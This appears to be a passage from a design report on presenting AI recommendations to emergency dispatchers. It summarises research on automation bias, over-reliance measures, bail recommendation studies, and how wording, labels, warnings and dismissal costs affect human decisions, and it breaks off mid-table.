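Going against a recommendation may carry more personal risk in one direction than the other. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. A judge who jails someone harmless will rarely hear of the mistake, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. People in such jobs are mainly under pressure to follow the cautious recommendation. The penalty doesn't have to come from a supervisor. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same pattern from loss aversion, the tendency to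 feel a loss more than an equal gain. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point, an error they would have avoided by following it hurts more than an ordinary error.

In their simplest example, the person and the machine each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the risky option goes wrong if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends the safe option if its number is above one half, and the risky option otherwise. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the share of wrong choices is as follows.

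| What the machine offers | Person departs freely | Person always follows |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25% | 25% |
| "Safe" or "risky" | 12.5% | 25% |
| "Safe", "risky", or "don't know" for the middle third of its numbers | 8.3% | 13.9% |

Advice halves the errors of a person who is willing to depart from it. When the personal penalty for departing is so high that the person never does, the whole benefit disappears, because the person's own estimate no longer affects the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation policy leads to worse decisions than no advice. This can't happen to someone who interprets the advice correctly and faces no such penalty. They also show that the distortion matters most in hard cases. An operator who is sure of the answer runs no risk of being blamed for an error, so the recommendation doesn't influence her.

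They therefore propose that if people follow a recommendation too readily, the system should give it less often, even in some cases where the machine would choose that action if it were deciding alone. A "don't know" answer helps because it tells the operator that the case is borderline and leaves her free to use her own evidence. Where the system shows a risk score that people read as a recommendation, withholding mid-range scores can improve decisions even though it removes information.

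All this assumes that the designer knows roughly how much operators fear departing from a recommendation, and that nobody blames operators for a bad outcome after a "don't know". An organisation can also reduce Δ directly by giving the same scrutiny to cases where operators followed the panel as to cases where they did not.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A recommendation can change decisions even when it tells people nothing new, according to the model in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Albright tested this on about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case, and could mention a risk level of low, moderate or high. The level came from a points checklist used to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The judge then decided within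 minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

On 8 June 2011 a new law introduced a recommendation of "lenient bail", meaning release without posting money, for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Judges already had access to the risk levels, so the recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk.

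Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from a base of 31%. Albright also compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Cases scoring 13 came with the recommendation, while nearly identical cases scoring 14 did not. After the law, cases just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain all of that gap, because the risk label also changed at the line and defendants just above it had more felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, on a base of 16%.

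The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently ignored before, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change. Albright examined the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, and estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30–40% in lenient decisions for these marginal cases. As a check, Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours with no risk factors, whose low risk any judge could see without a label. Lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 points for them too.

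This is strong evidence that a recommendation can affect a decision separately from the prediction behind it. A crisis-hotline experiment separated the two by changing only the phrasing. The reason for the effect is less certain. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face if a release went wrong, because whoever wrote it would share that blame. The results fit that account, but they would also fit if judges felt they owed the legislature some deference, or found agreeing a little easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. A recommendation written into state law has an authority that a software vendor's panel lacks, so a dispatch centre shouldn't expect an effect of the same size.

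Evidence from elections supports the blame explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined judges in competitive partisan elections, for whom a wrong release is most politically risky just before the vote. In that period, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The algorithm's advice was no more informative in the weeks before an election than in the weeks after it, so better information can't explain why judges followed it more.

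Even in Kentucky, though, the recommendation did not settle every case, and roughly seven in ten defendants just below the dividing line still had to post money after the law. An American Constitution Society (2018) brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The brief doesn't contradict the bail study, because incarceration is a different outcome from the terms of bail, but it is a reason not to assume advice that changes a decision will also change what happens to people.

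### Following advice for some people and not others

The average effect of advice may not show whose cases it affects. An operator might accept a recommendation when it matches what she already expects of a group and reject it when it doesn't, a pattern that researchers call selective adherence. If the panel shows "Send police" equally often for callers from two neighbourhoods, but dispatchers follow it mainly for one of them, policing will be uneven and an audit of the model alone won't detect the problem.

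Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, tested whether people follow algorithmic advice more when it agrees with a stereotype. Members of the public did, but the researchers did not find the pattern when they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. The experimental evidence that officials in particular behave this way is therefore weak.

Court records are more concerning. Earlier slides by Albright on the Kentucky cases report that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, in which a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all predicted whether the judge would depart from the algorithm's advice. Records like these show that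 the freedom to override, which is supposed to protect people from a bad model, can lead to unequal treatment. They can't establish that a stereotype was the cause, because a judge may also know things about a defendant that the score leaves out. A dispatch centre can check for unequal treatment by comparing override rates between groups of callers for whom the panel gave the same advice.

### Measuring whether advice is still advice

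An acceptance rate alone can't show whether operators are checking suggestions carefully or deferring to them, as the two banks with 98% agreement showed. Suppose the panel makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right. One operator accepts those 90 and rejects the ten wrong ones. Another also accepts 90, but nine of those are wrong, so this operator has caught only one of the ten errors.

Two further rates show the difference between the operators. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that a person rejects. The careful operator scores zero on both. Her colleague's over-reliance is 90%, because he accepts nine of the ten wrong suggestions, and his under-reliance is 10%, because he rejects nine of the 90 right ones. He therefore accepts 90% of the panel's suggestions whether they are right or wrong.

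These rates still can't show what the advice changed, because he may have reached the same answers without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure sound use of AI advice, and in 20 of them participants made a choice before they saw the advice and another afterwards. That procedure allows two more measures, which count only cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed:

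- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the less careful operator has two options on each call and records a first choice. His first choice is right on 80 of the 100 calls.

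| Situation | Calls | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| He and the panel are both right | 72 | Keeps his choice on all 72 |
| He is wrong and the panel is right | 18 | Switches on 9 |
| He is right and the panel is wrong | 8 | Switches on 7 |
| He and the panel are both wrong | 2 | Keeps his choice on both |

The operator's relative AI reliance is 50% and his relative self-reliance is 12.5%. He changed 16 choices after seeing the panel's recommendations, nine for the better and seven for the worse, which raised his correct calls from 80 to 82. If he had always followed the panel, he would have made 90 correct calls. The 90% acceptance rate doesn't show how often the recommendations improved or worsened his choices.

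There is also no agreed point at which reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions in use. Under the first, people over-rely if they accept suggestions more often than the system is right. This operator does not, since both figures are 90%. Under the second, they over-rely if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. He accepts both equally often, so he does not over-rely by this definition either. Under the third and strictest, they over-rely if they give up a right answer for wrong advice more often than they give up a wrong answer for right advice. He gives up a right answer for wrong advice in seven cases out of eight, and a wrong answer for right advice in nine out of 18, so by this definition he relies on the panel far too much. An organisation that reports "no over-reliance" should say which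 definition it used.

Real clinicians can err in the opposite direction. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed four studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, covering MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and endoscopy. Agreement between the clinicians' final answers and the AI's reached 81%. To measure how much of this agreement the AI caused, the researchers scored how closely the final answers agreed with the AI's and subtracted the same score for the clinicians' first answers. The difference was greatest for X-rays, at 0.27.

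For MRI scans they found strong "self-anchoring", in which a clinician starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and keeps the wrong answer anyway. The odds of that happening were almost seven times the odds of the clinician switching to the correct answer. Anyone who worried only about automation bias would have tried to make these clinicians more sceptical of the AI, when they were already rejecting advice that would have corrected them. (Readers who compare papers should watch the vocabulary, since Campagner and colleagues call a switch to the AI's correct answer "beneficial over-reliance".)

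Asking for a first choice may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Clinicians who make a diagnosis before seeing the advice may defend that diagnosis, or they may judge the advice better than colleagues who saw it first, because they have already looked closely at the case. Most consoles show the suggestion straight away, so results from two-step experiments may not apply to them. The results are also limited because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

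A dispatch centre could avoid the problem by hiding the panel on a random sample of calls and comparing H, F, d′ and c with and without it. If d′ is higher with the panel, dispatchers are getting information from it. If only c has moved, the panel has changed which mistakes they make, and the centre must decide whether it prefers the new ones. To make the comparison, the centre has to learn afterwards what each call needed. It may never find out about calls to which it sent no crew, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Test calls with deliberately wrong suggestions can fill part of that gap. Experimenters have used a similar method, planting dangerous commands among those they asked people to approve.

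## Showing that an output is a suggestion: wording, labels and screen layout

A dispatch centre that wants its dispatchers to treat the panel's output as advice can reword the output, label it as a suggestion, show how confident the model is, warn that the model makes mistakes, or move the panel away from the call data. These changes are easy to make, but they are useful only if they lead dispatchers to reject mostly bad advice. Any of them can fail by making dispatchers follow the panel less overall, so that they reject good advice along with bad.

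*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that richer displays can change how often people follow an AI without helping them tell correct advice from wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of trials, which works out at 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Similarly, recommendations changed the threshold of people solving word puzzles but not their sensitivity.

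### Recommendations and flags on a crisis hotline

An early experiment varied the wording of advice separately from the quality of the model behind it. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

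One group worked without AI. The other four received advice from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is primitive by current standards. The researchers used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. An unbiased version suggested police equally often for all demographic groups. Some participants saw recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw flags, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and no flag where the model would have recommended medical help.

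The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men in the same situations.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
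| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

*Statistically significant. The comparison is with white men, or with men whose religion the summary did not mention.

Biased recommendations produced a disparity in both groups of participants, and clinical training did not protect against it. Biased flags produced no significant disparity.

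The difference between 1.54 and 1.12 is less certain than the asterisks make it look. The 95% confidence intervals run from 1.06 to 2.25 and from 0.76 to 1.65. These overlap a good deal, so the two figures alone don't establish that flags reduced the racial disparity. The evidence on how far people followed the advice is stronger. When the biased model recommended police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.82 times as high. When it raised a flag instead, the odds ratio was 0.87, which is not significantly different from no effect.

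Flags also had less influence than recommendations when the model was unbiased. Clinicians still made some use of flags, with an odds ratio of 1.57 compared with 2.74 for recommendations. Non-experts made no significant use of them (odds ratio 1.18, compared with 2.87 for recommendations). Replacing "Send police" with a flag may therefore reduce the harm from a bad model but also lose a centre much of the benefit of a good one.

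Adam and colleagues did not score the choices as right or wrong, so their experiment can't show which wording led to better decisions overall. The wordings also differed in several ways. The recommendation named an action, included "you should" and came with every call, while the flag named no action and appeared on only some calls. Participants could have taken a missing flag for an all-clear. The written summaries they read stated race and religion outright, and the researchers accept that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that the unaided group didn't show.

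### Recommendations in timed trauma cases

Recommendations looked better in an experiment with specialists under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other trauma providers, and analysed the decisions of 34. Each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real cases that had been hard to judge. A voice described each case for 73 to 108 seconds, and the participant had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other procedures.

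Participants had no AI support in three cases. In three others, a display collected the vital signs and injuries as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also showed a risk prediction and recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so that each participant was due to receive nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones.

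| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 (not significant) | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 (not significant) | 0.96 to 2.14 |

The first row shows that the full display helped. The third row shows no significant difference between the two displays when compared directly, so the first two rows don't establish that the recommendation made the difference. With 34 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the displays.

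The timing of the answers also makes it hard to credit the recommendation with the whole improvement. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing a correct recommendation only 15 times. Final answers given before the voice had finished were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the information-only cases, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of this gap may arise because these early answers exclude mistakes that participants later corrected.

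Eighteen providers said they had considered the recommendations, some because a conflicting one made them stop and think, and twelve said they had ignored them. Some providers worried that going against a recommendation could lose them their team's trust or have legal consequences. In earlier interviews about the design, one physician objected to a display that showed only "medium risk" and asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Some operators evidently want a recommended action, and will try to work one out if the display gives only a description.

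The results of the two experiments are compatible. A recommendation seems to influence people more than a description does, which is harmful when the researchers have deliberately biased the model and can be helpful when three quarters of the advice is right. The experiments also compared different things. The information display in the trauma experiment summarised evidence, whereas a flag such as "risk of violence" is already the model's assessment. So neither experiment shows which wording is better for a dispatcher with forty seconds to choose.

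### Lists and reasoning from language models

Newer language models can present the same advice in many forms, such as a list of options or a page of reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each in their own words. A control group had no AI, and the rest saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model released in 2023.

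| Output | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| A ranked list of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

A list of options helped least in this experiment, although the FDA treats a list as less directive than a single answer and it seems to leave more of the choice to the professional. The trade summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the list also raised the risk that radiologists would follow incorrect advice. This may be because a wrong first item looks more credible when four weaker alternatives follow it.

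The reasoning may have worked because it gave radiologists something to check against the images. But GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists had better advice as well as a different format. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, radiologists still did clearly better with the reasoning than with no AI, but its lead over a single diagnosis was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The reasoning also averaged 189 words, which a dispatcher would have trouble reading while talking to a caller.

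### Labels that name the source

A label such as "AI suggestion" shows the operator that the output came from a machine and that they are free to reject it. Experimenters have mostly tested the first point. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the proper mark. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had, then asked all of them what mark the work deserved.

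When the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.39 points from the proper mark, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who believed it came from an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22%. Accepting the 5 would have left an error of three points, so both groups corrected about half of the error. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

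The AI label didn't make teachers more careful, and with harsh marks it made them slightly less careful. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in the harsh and lenient cases alike. Teachers gave those ratings after marking the work, so the ratings may be a result of how they marked rather than a cause of it.

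People can also believe a label without it changing how they respond. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans and varied what participants were told about the author. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that most participants believed the labels. The messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, regardless of the label.

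Policy messages and exam marks differ greatly from a work console, and neither experiment tested the word "suggestion". A label that reminds operators they may disagree could work better than one that only identifies the machine as the source. But these results give little reason to expect a word or two above the output to have much effect.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

Many products carry a standing notice that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on such notices. Participants sorted pictures of tissue samples by which of two cell colours was more common. The simulated AI gave a wrong answer on 10 of 60 samples, always those with the same mixture of colours.

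| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | No accuracy information | 29% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2: 198 adults | No warning | about 30% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% |
| 3: 243 adults | No warning | 35% |
| | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
| | Same warning, but no AI help | 4% |

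Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error. In the first experiment, "20% wrong" appeared to work better than "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. Only "20% wrong" did significantly better than no information, and only in the second half of the trials with AI. The general warning worked in the second experiment, but when the researchers repeated it in the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was on.

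The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had received no warning still made more errors on those samples than people who had never had AI help (24% against 6%). Those who had been warned made 15%, not significantly more than the unaided group. The task was so easy that people working alone made very few mistakes, so good advice could hardly help them. The experiments therefore can't show whether a warning would also lead people to reject advice they needed.

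In medicine, some people already give AI advice little weight. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in ambiguous cases, then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. The students changed 15.9% of diagnoses with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it. They gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average performed no better with them. A reminder that AI makes mistakes would be the wrong remedy for either group.

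A general warning also doesn't help people judge a particular output. In an experiment with 500 people looking for health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks lowered trust in language models without making people more confident about when to rely on them. Professor Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the marking experiment, similarly says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong, as well as hear that AI can be wrong.

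Warnings may work better when they appear with the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from chatbots that steer them towards a particular choice. Participants followed the chatbot's recommendation 71.7% of the time with no protection, 60.0% with a warning beforehand, and 53.7% when software warned them during the conversation. Only the warning during the conversation reduced the rate significantly compared with no protection. Although participants followed the advice less often, none of the warnings made them better at flagging manipulation.

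### Stated confidence

Confidence ratings that vary from case to case could, in principle, help an operator see which suggestions to doubt. In a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each case, which the researchers derived from the averaged output of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

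This is the most encouraging of these results, and it involves a fairly recent model. But the physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The light also did more than present ChatGPT's advice, because it added a second opinion from other models. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would want in a system it used. When errors are rare, a light that sometimes turns red for good advice could do as much harm as good.

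A model's output can also express uncertainty in words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on an answer when it includes a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure". This is an improvement only if the answers marked as uncertain are more likely to be wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that only some ways of expressing uncertainty have helped people rely on models appropriately.

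The opposite fault is wording that sounds more confident than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Plain labels can also mislead people. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

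### A separate place on the screen

Operators in a nuclear control room act on readings from qualified instruments, which the plant has formally tested and approved for that use. *HSI Architecture*, a design guide for adding AI to control rooms, requires AI output to look different from these readings. The output should have its own display area, colours and borders, and a clear "AI Advisory" label, and designers should never mix it with direct instrument readings. If an AI's estimate of a pressure looks like a gauge, operators may unknowingly trust it as much as a real gauge.

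Separation also helps the operator check the AI. An operator who doubts the AI's diagnosis can compare it with the instruments only if the operator knows which numbers came from them. The dispatch console has the same weakness. If the model writes "man appears drunk" into the call notes, a colleague who takes over the call may think the caller said it and treat it as independent support for the panel's recommendation, when both came from the model.

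The guide also limits AI output to fixed types, such as a trend analysis or a recommended procedure, so that operators don't have to interpret free text under time pressure. Its reasons are sensible, but it isn't a regulator's rule and doesn't report experiments. Operators can check a suggestion if reliable data stays visible and distinct, but they still have to look at that data, which the students Skitka studied often failed to do.

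Aviation uses colour in a similar way. US design rules for airliners reserve red for warnings that need an immediate response, so advisory alerts cannot be red. Aviation uses the word "advisory" less consistently. Pilots are normally required to follow a collision-avoidance system's "resolution advisory" to climb or descend, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A dispatch centre that borrows the word should tell its dispatchers which meaning it intends.

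### When the label and the sentence disagree

"Send police" is grammatically a command, even on a console where the dispatcher may ignore it. If the panel chooses from a fixed list of messages, a designer can reword the message once. A language model writes a new sentence for each call, so the panel could show "You might consider police" on one call and "You need to send police immediately" on the next, both under the label "suggestion".

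The choice of verb probably matters. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a comparison of the language of obligation in human and AI text, cites evidence that people take "you should" more strongly as a norm than they take a descriptive statement. It found the largest differences in "should", "have to" and "had to", and describes AI text as weaker in this respect. Models may therefore not be especially prone to giving orders, but this is an average, and a dispatcher could still see a suggestion worded as an order. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, has a category for advice such as "you need to" that bypasses the user's own judgement, and another for confident claims about uncertain matters.

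A centre can automatically check whether its model words advice as optional. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes instructions for a second language model that does this. "You could" and "consider" pass, while "you have to" fails, however warm the tone. "Taking X seriously is important" also fails, because it is an instruction phrased as an observation. The check covers only wording, so a suggestion worded as optional would pass even if it left out the evidence against it.

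The message about the man at the bus stop could take any of these four forms.

| Form | Message | What it leaves to the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Send police now." | Whether to comply |
| Recommendation | "Consider police: caller reports shouting." | Whether shouting is a good enough reason |
| Descriptive flag | "Possible violence: caller reports shouting. No threat or weapon mentioned." | How serious the risk is and whom to send |
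| Question | "Has he threatened or hit anyone?" | Getting the answer from the caller, then choosing |

The command gives the dispatcher nothing to check. The recommendation is just as quick to read and shows how little evidence supports it, which might remind her that a man with low blood sugar can also shout and fall. The flag also lists what the caller has not reported, but the model can include this only if the transcript is complete.

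Only the question form could bring in new evidence. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. A dispatcher with the caller still on the line can use such a question immediately, though it takes a few seconds. But a question can also steer her. A question only about violence may keep her from asking whether the man is diabetic.

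## How easy a suggestion should be to ignore

Even a well-worded suggestion will sometimes be useless, and the operator then has to get past it. The dispatcher could do so in five ways, which take different amounts of time. The times here are illustrative.

| What the dispatcher does | Time | Attention and place in the task | Exposure to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the panel | A glance | The message stays in view and may keep drawing her eye | The log can't show whether she saw it |
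| Dismisses it with a click | About a second | She looks away from her notes briefly, then the panel is clear | The log shows that she removed it |
| Rejects it with a reason | Ten seconds or so | She stops taking notes and may miss what the caller says | Her reason may defend her later, or count against her if she wrote it in a hurry |
| Snoozes it, so that it returns later | A second now, a glance later | It interrupts her twice, the second time perhaps at a worse moment | If the man attacks someone in between, the log shows that she put the warning off |
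| Switches suggestions off | A few seconds, once | She has no more interruptions, and no more help | She has turned down advice that she never saw |

A dispatcher who fears an inquiry has a reason to leave the panel open, because clicking to dismiss it proves that she noticed the message. She can leave it open only if it doesn't cover her notes. The time spent on each suggestion also adds up over a shift. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* cites a survey in which doctors spent 49 minutes a day on about 56 alerts, a little under a minute each.

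### Efficient dismissal, and what it assumes

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known design rule on this point. Its eighth guideline, "support efficient dismissal", is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, reduced 168 recommendations from industry and academic sources to 18 guidelines. They split an early rule about calling up, correcting and dismissing a service into three so that an evaluator could check each one separately, and a console can do well on one and badly on another.

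They then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. The practitioners found every guideline followed or broken in every product category. One example of easy dismissal was a shopping site that put its recommendations low on the page, where customers could scroll past them. These findings are good evidence that the guideline applies widely, but the exercise didn't test whether easy dismissal leads to better choices. That question matters more for dispatchers than for shoppers, because a patient may die if a dispatcher overlooks a correct warning.

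Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, object that people can dismiss a bad output only after noticing it and judging it to be bad. Glassman once searched for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. The AI answer gave rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for women over 35, and a second automatic answer on the same page gave the same figures. Both answers had taken the figures from one website, where they applied only to women using assisted reproduction. The site also gave an even higher rate for younger women, which both answers left out. Glassman could easily have dismissed either answer, but nothing on the page gave her a reason to.

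They propose showing people enough of the original material to notice and judge the AI's choices without much extra work. One tool they describe keeps the whole document legible and makes some words more prominent than others, whereas a summary would leave text out. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) applies the same idea to legal professionals, for whom overlooking an omission can have serious consequences.

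The objection adds two conditions to the guideline without overturning it. It matters more for the transcript than for "Send police", which the dispatcher can see and compare with what she has heard. If the software drops the words "he's diabetic" from the transcript, she has nothing to dismiss, and a colleague who takes over the call will not know the caller said them.

### When to stay silent, ask or act

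If a system withholds a suggestion, the operator doesn't have to dismiss it. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when a system should interrupt, using LookOut, an assistant he built for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability, *p*, that the user wanted to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar without asking, with an appointment filled in for the user to edit and save.

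Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value, or utility, between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented.

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each case is. Acting is worth 1.0 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is *p*. Silence is worth 0.2*p* + 1.0 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.8*p*. If the system could only act or stay silent, it should act once *p* passes the point where the two are equal:

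*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

*C* is what the user loses when the system acts unasked and unwanted, and *B* is what the user gains when the help is welcome. Here *C* is 1.0 and *B* is 0.8, so *p*\* is about 56%.

Adding the option to ask replaces the single threshold with two. Asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the action, so silence is best when the probability that the user wants it is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 80%, and acting is best above 80%.

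Unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises *C* and the threshold, while missing help does more harm when someone is in a hurry, which raises *B* and lowers the threshold. Both apply to a dispatcher in the middle of a call, so the console should hold back suggestions that would save her a little effort and still show those that could change which vehicle she sends.

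For a console in advisory mode, "acting" means displaying "Send police", since the console doesn't dispatch cars itself. "Asking" could mean showing a small mark that the operator opens if she wants advice. LookOut offered something similar to users who preferred to start it themselves. They could have a red tick appear on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, and could hover over the icon to see what it would have done.

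If LookOut asked a question and the user didn't respond, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without creating an appointment. It waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help, or when it detected "hmm" or "uh". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to answer. He also measured how long people read a message before they were ready for an offer of help, and made LookOut wait longer before making an offer when the message was long. The paper doesn't report whether people worked better with it.

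The model applies to dispatch, but it needs adjusting because Horvitz's *p* is the chance that the user *wants* the service, and a dispatcher can need a warning she doesn't want. The utilities have to include what happens to the man at the bus stop as well as how the dispatcher feels about the interruption.

### The cost of a dismissal in seconds

Suppose a suggestion is useful 30% of the time and then saves the operator 20 seconds. Reading it takes 2 seconds whether or not it is useful, and the operator dismisses it the other 70% of the time. If a dismissal takes *d* seconds, the average gain is:

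0.3 × 20 − 2 − 0.7*d* = 4 − 0.7*d*

| Time to dismiss | Average gain per suggestion | Share that must be useful to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds (ignoring it) | 4 seconds | 10% |
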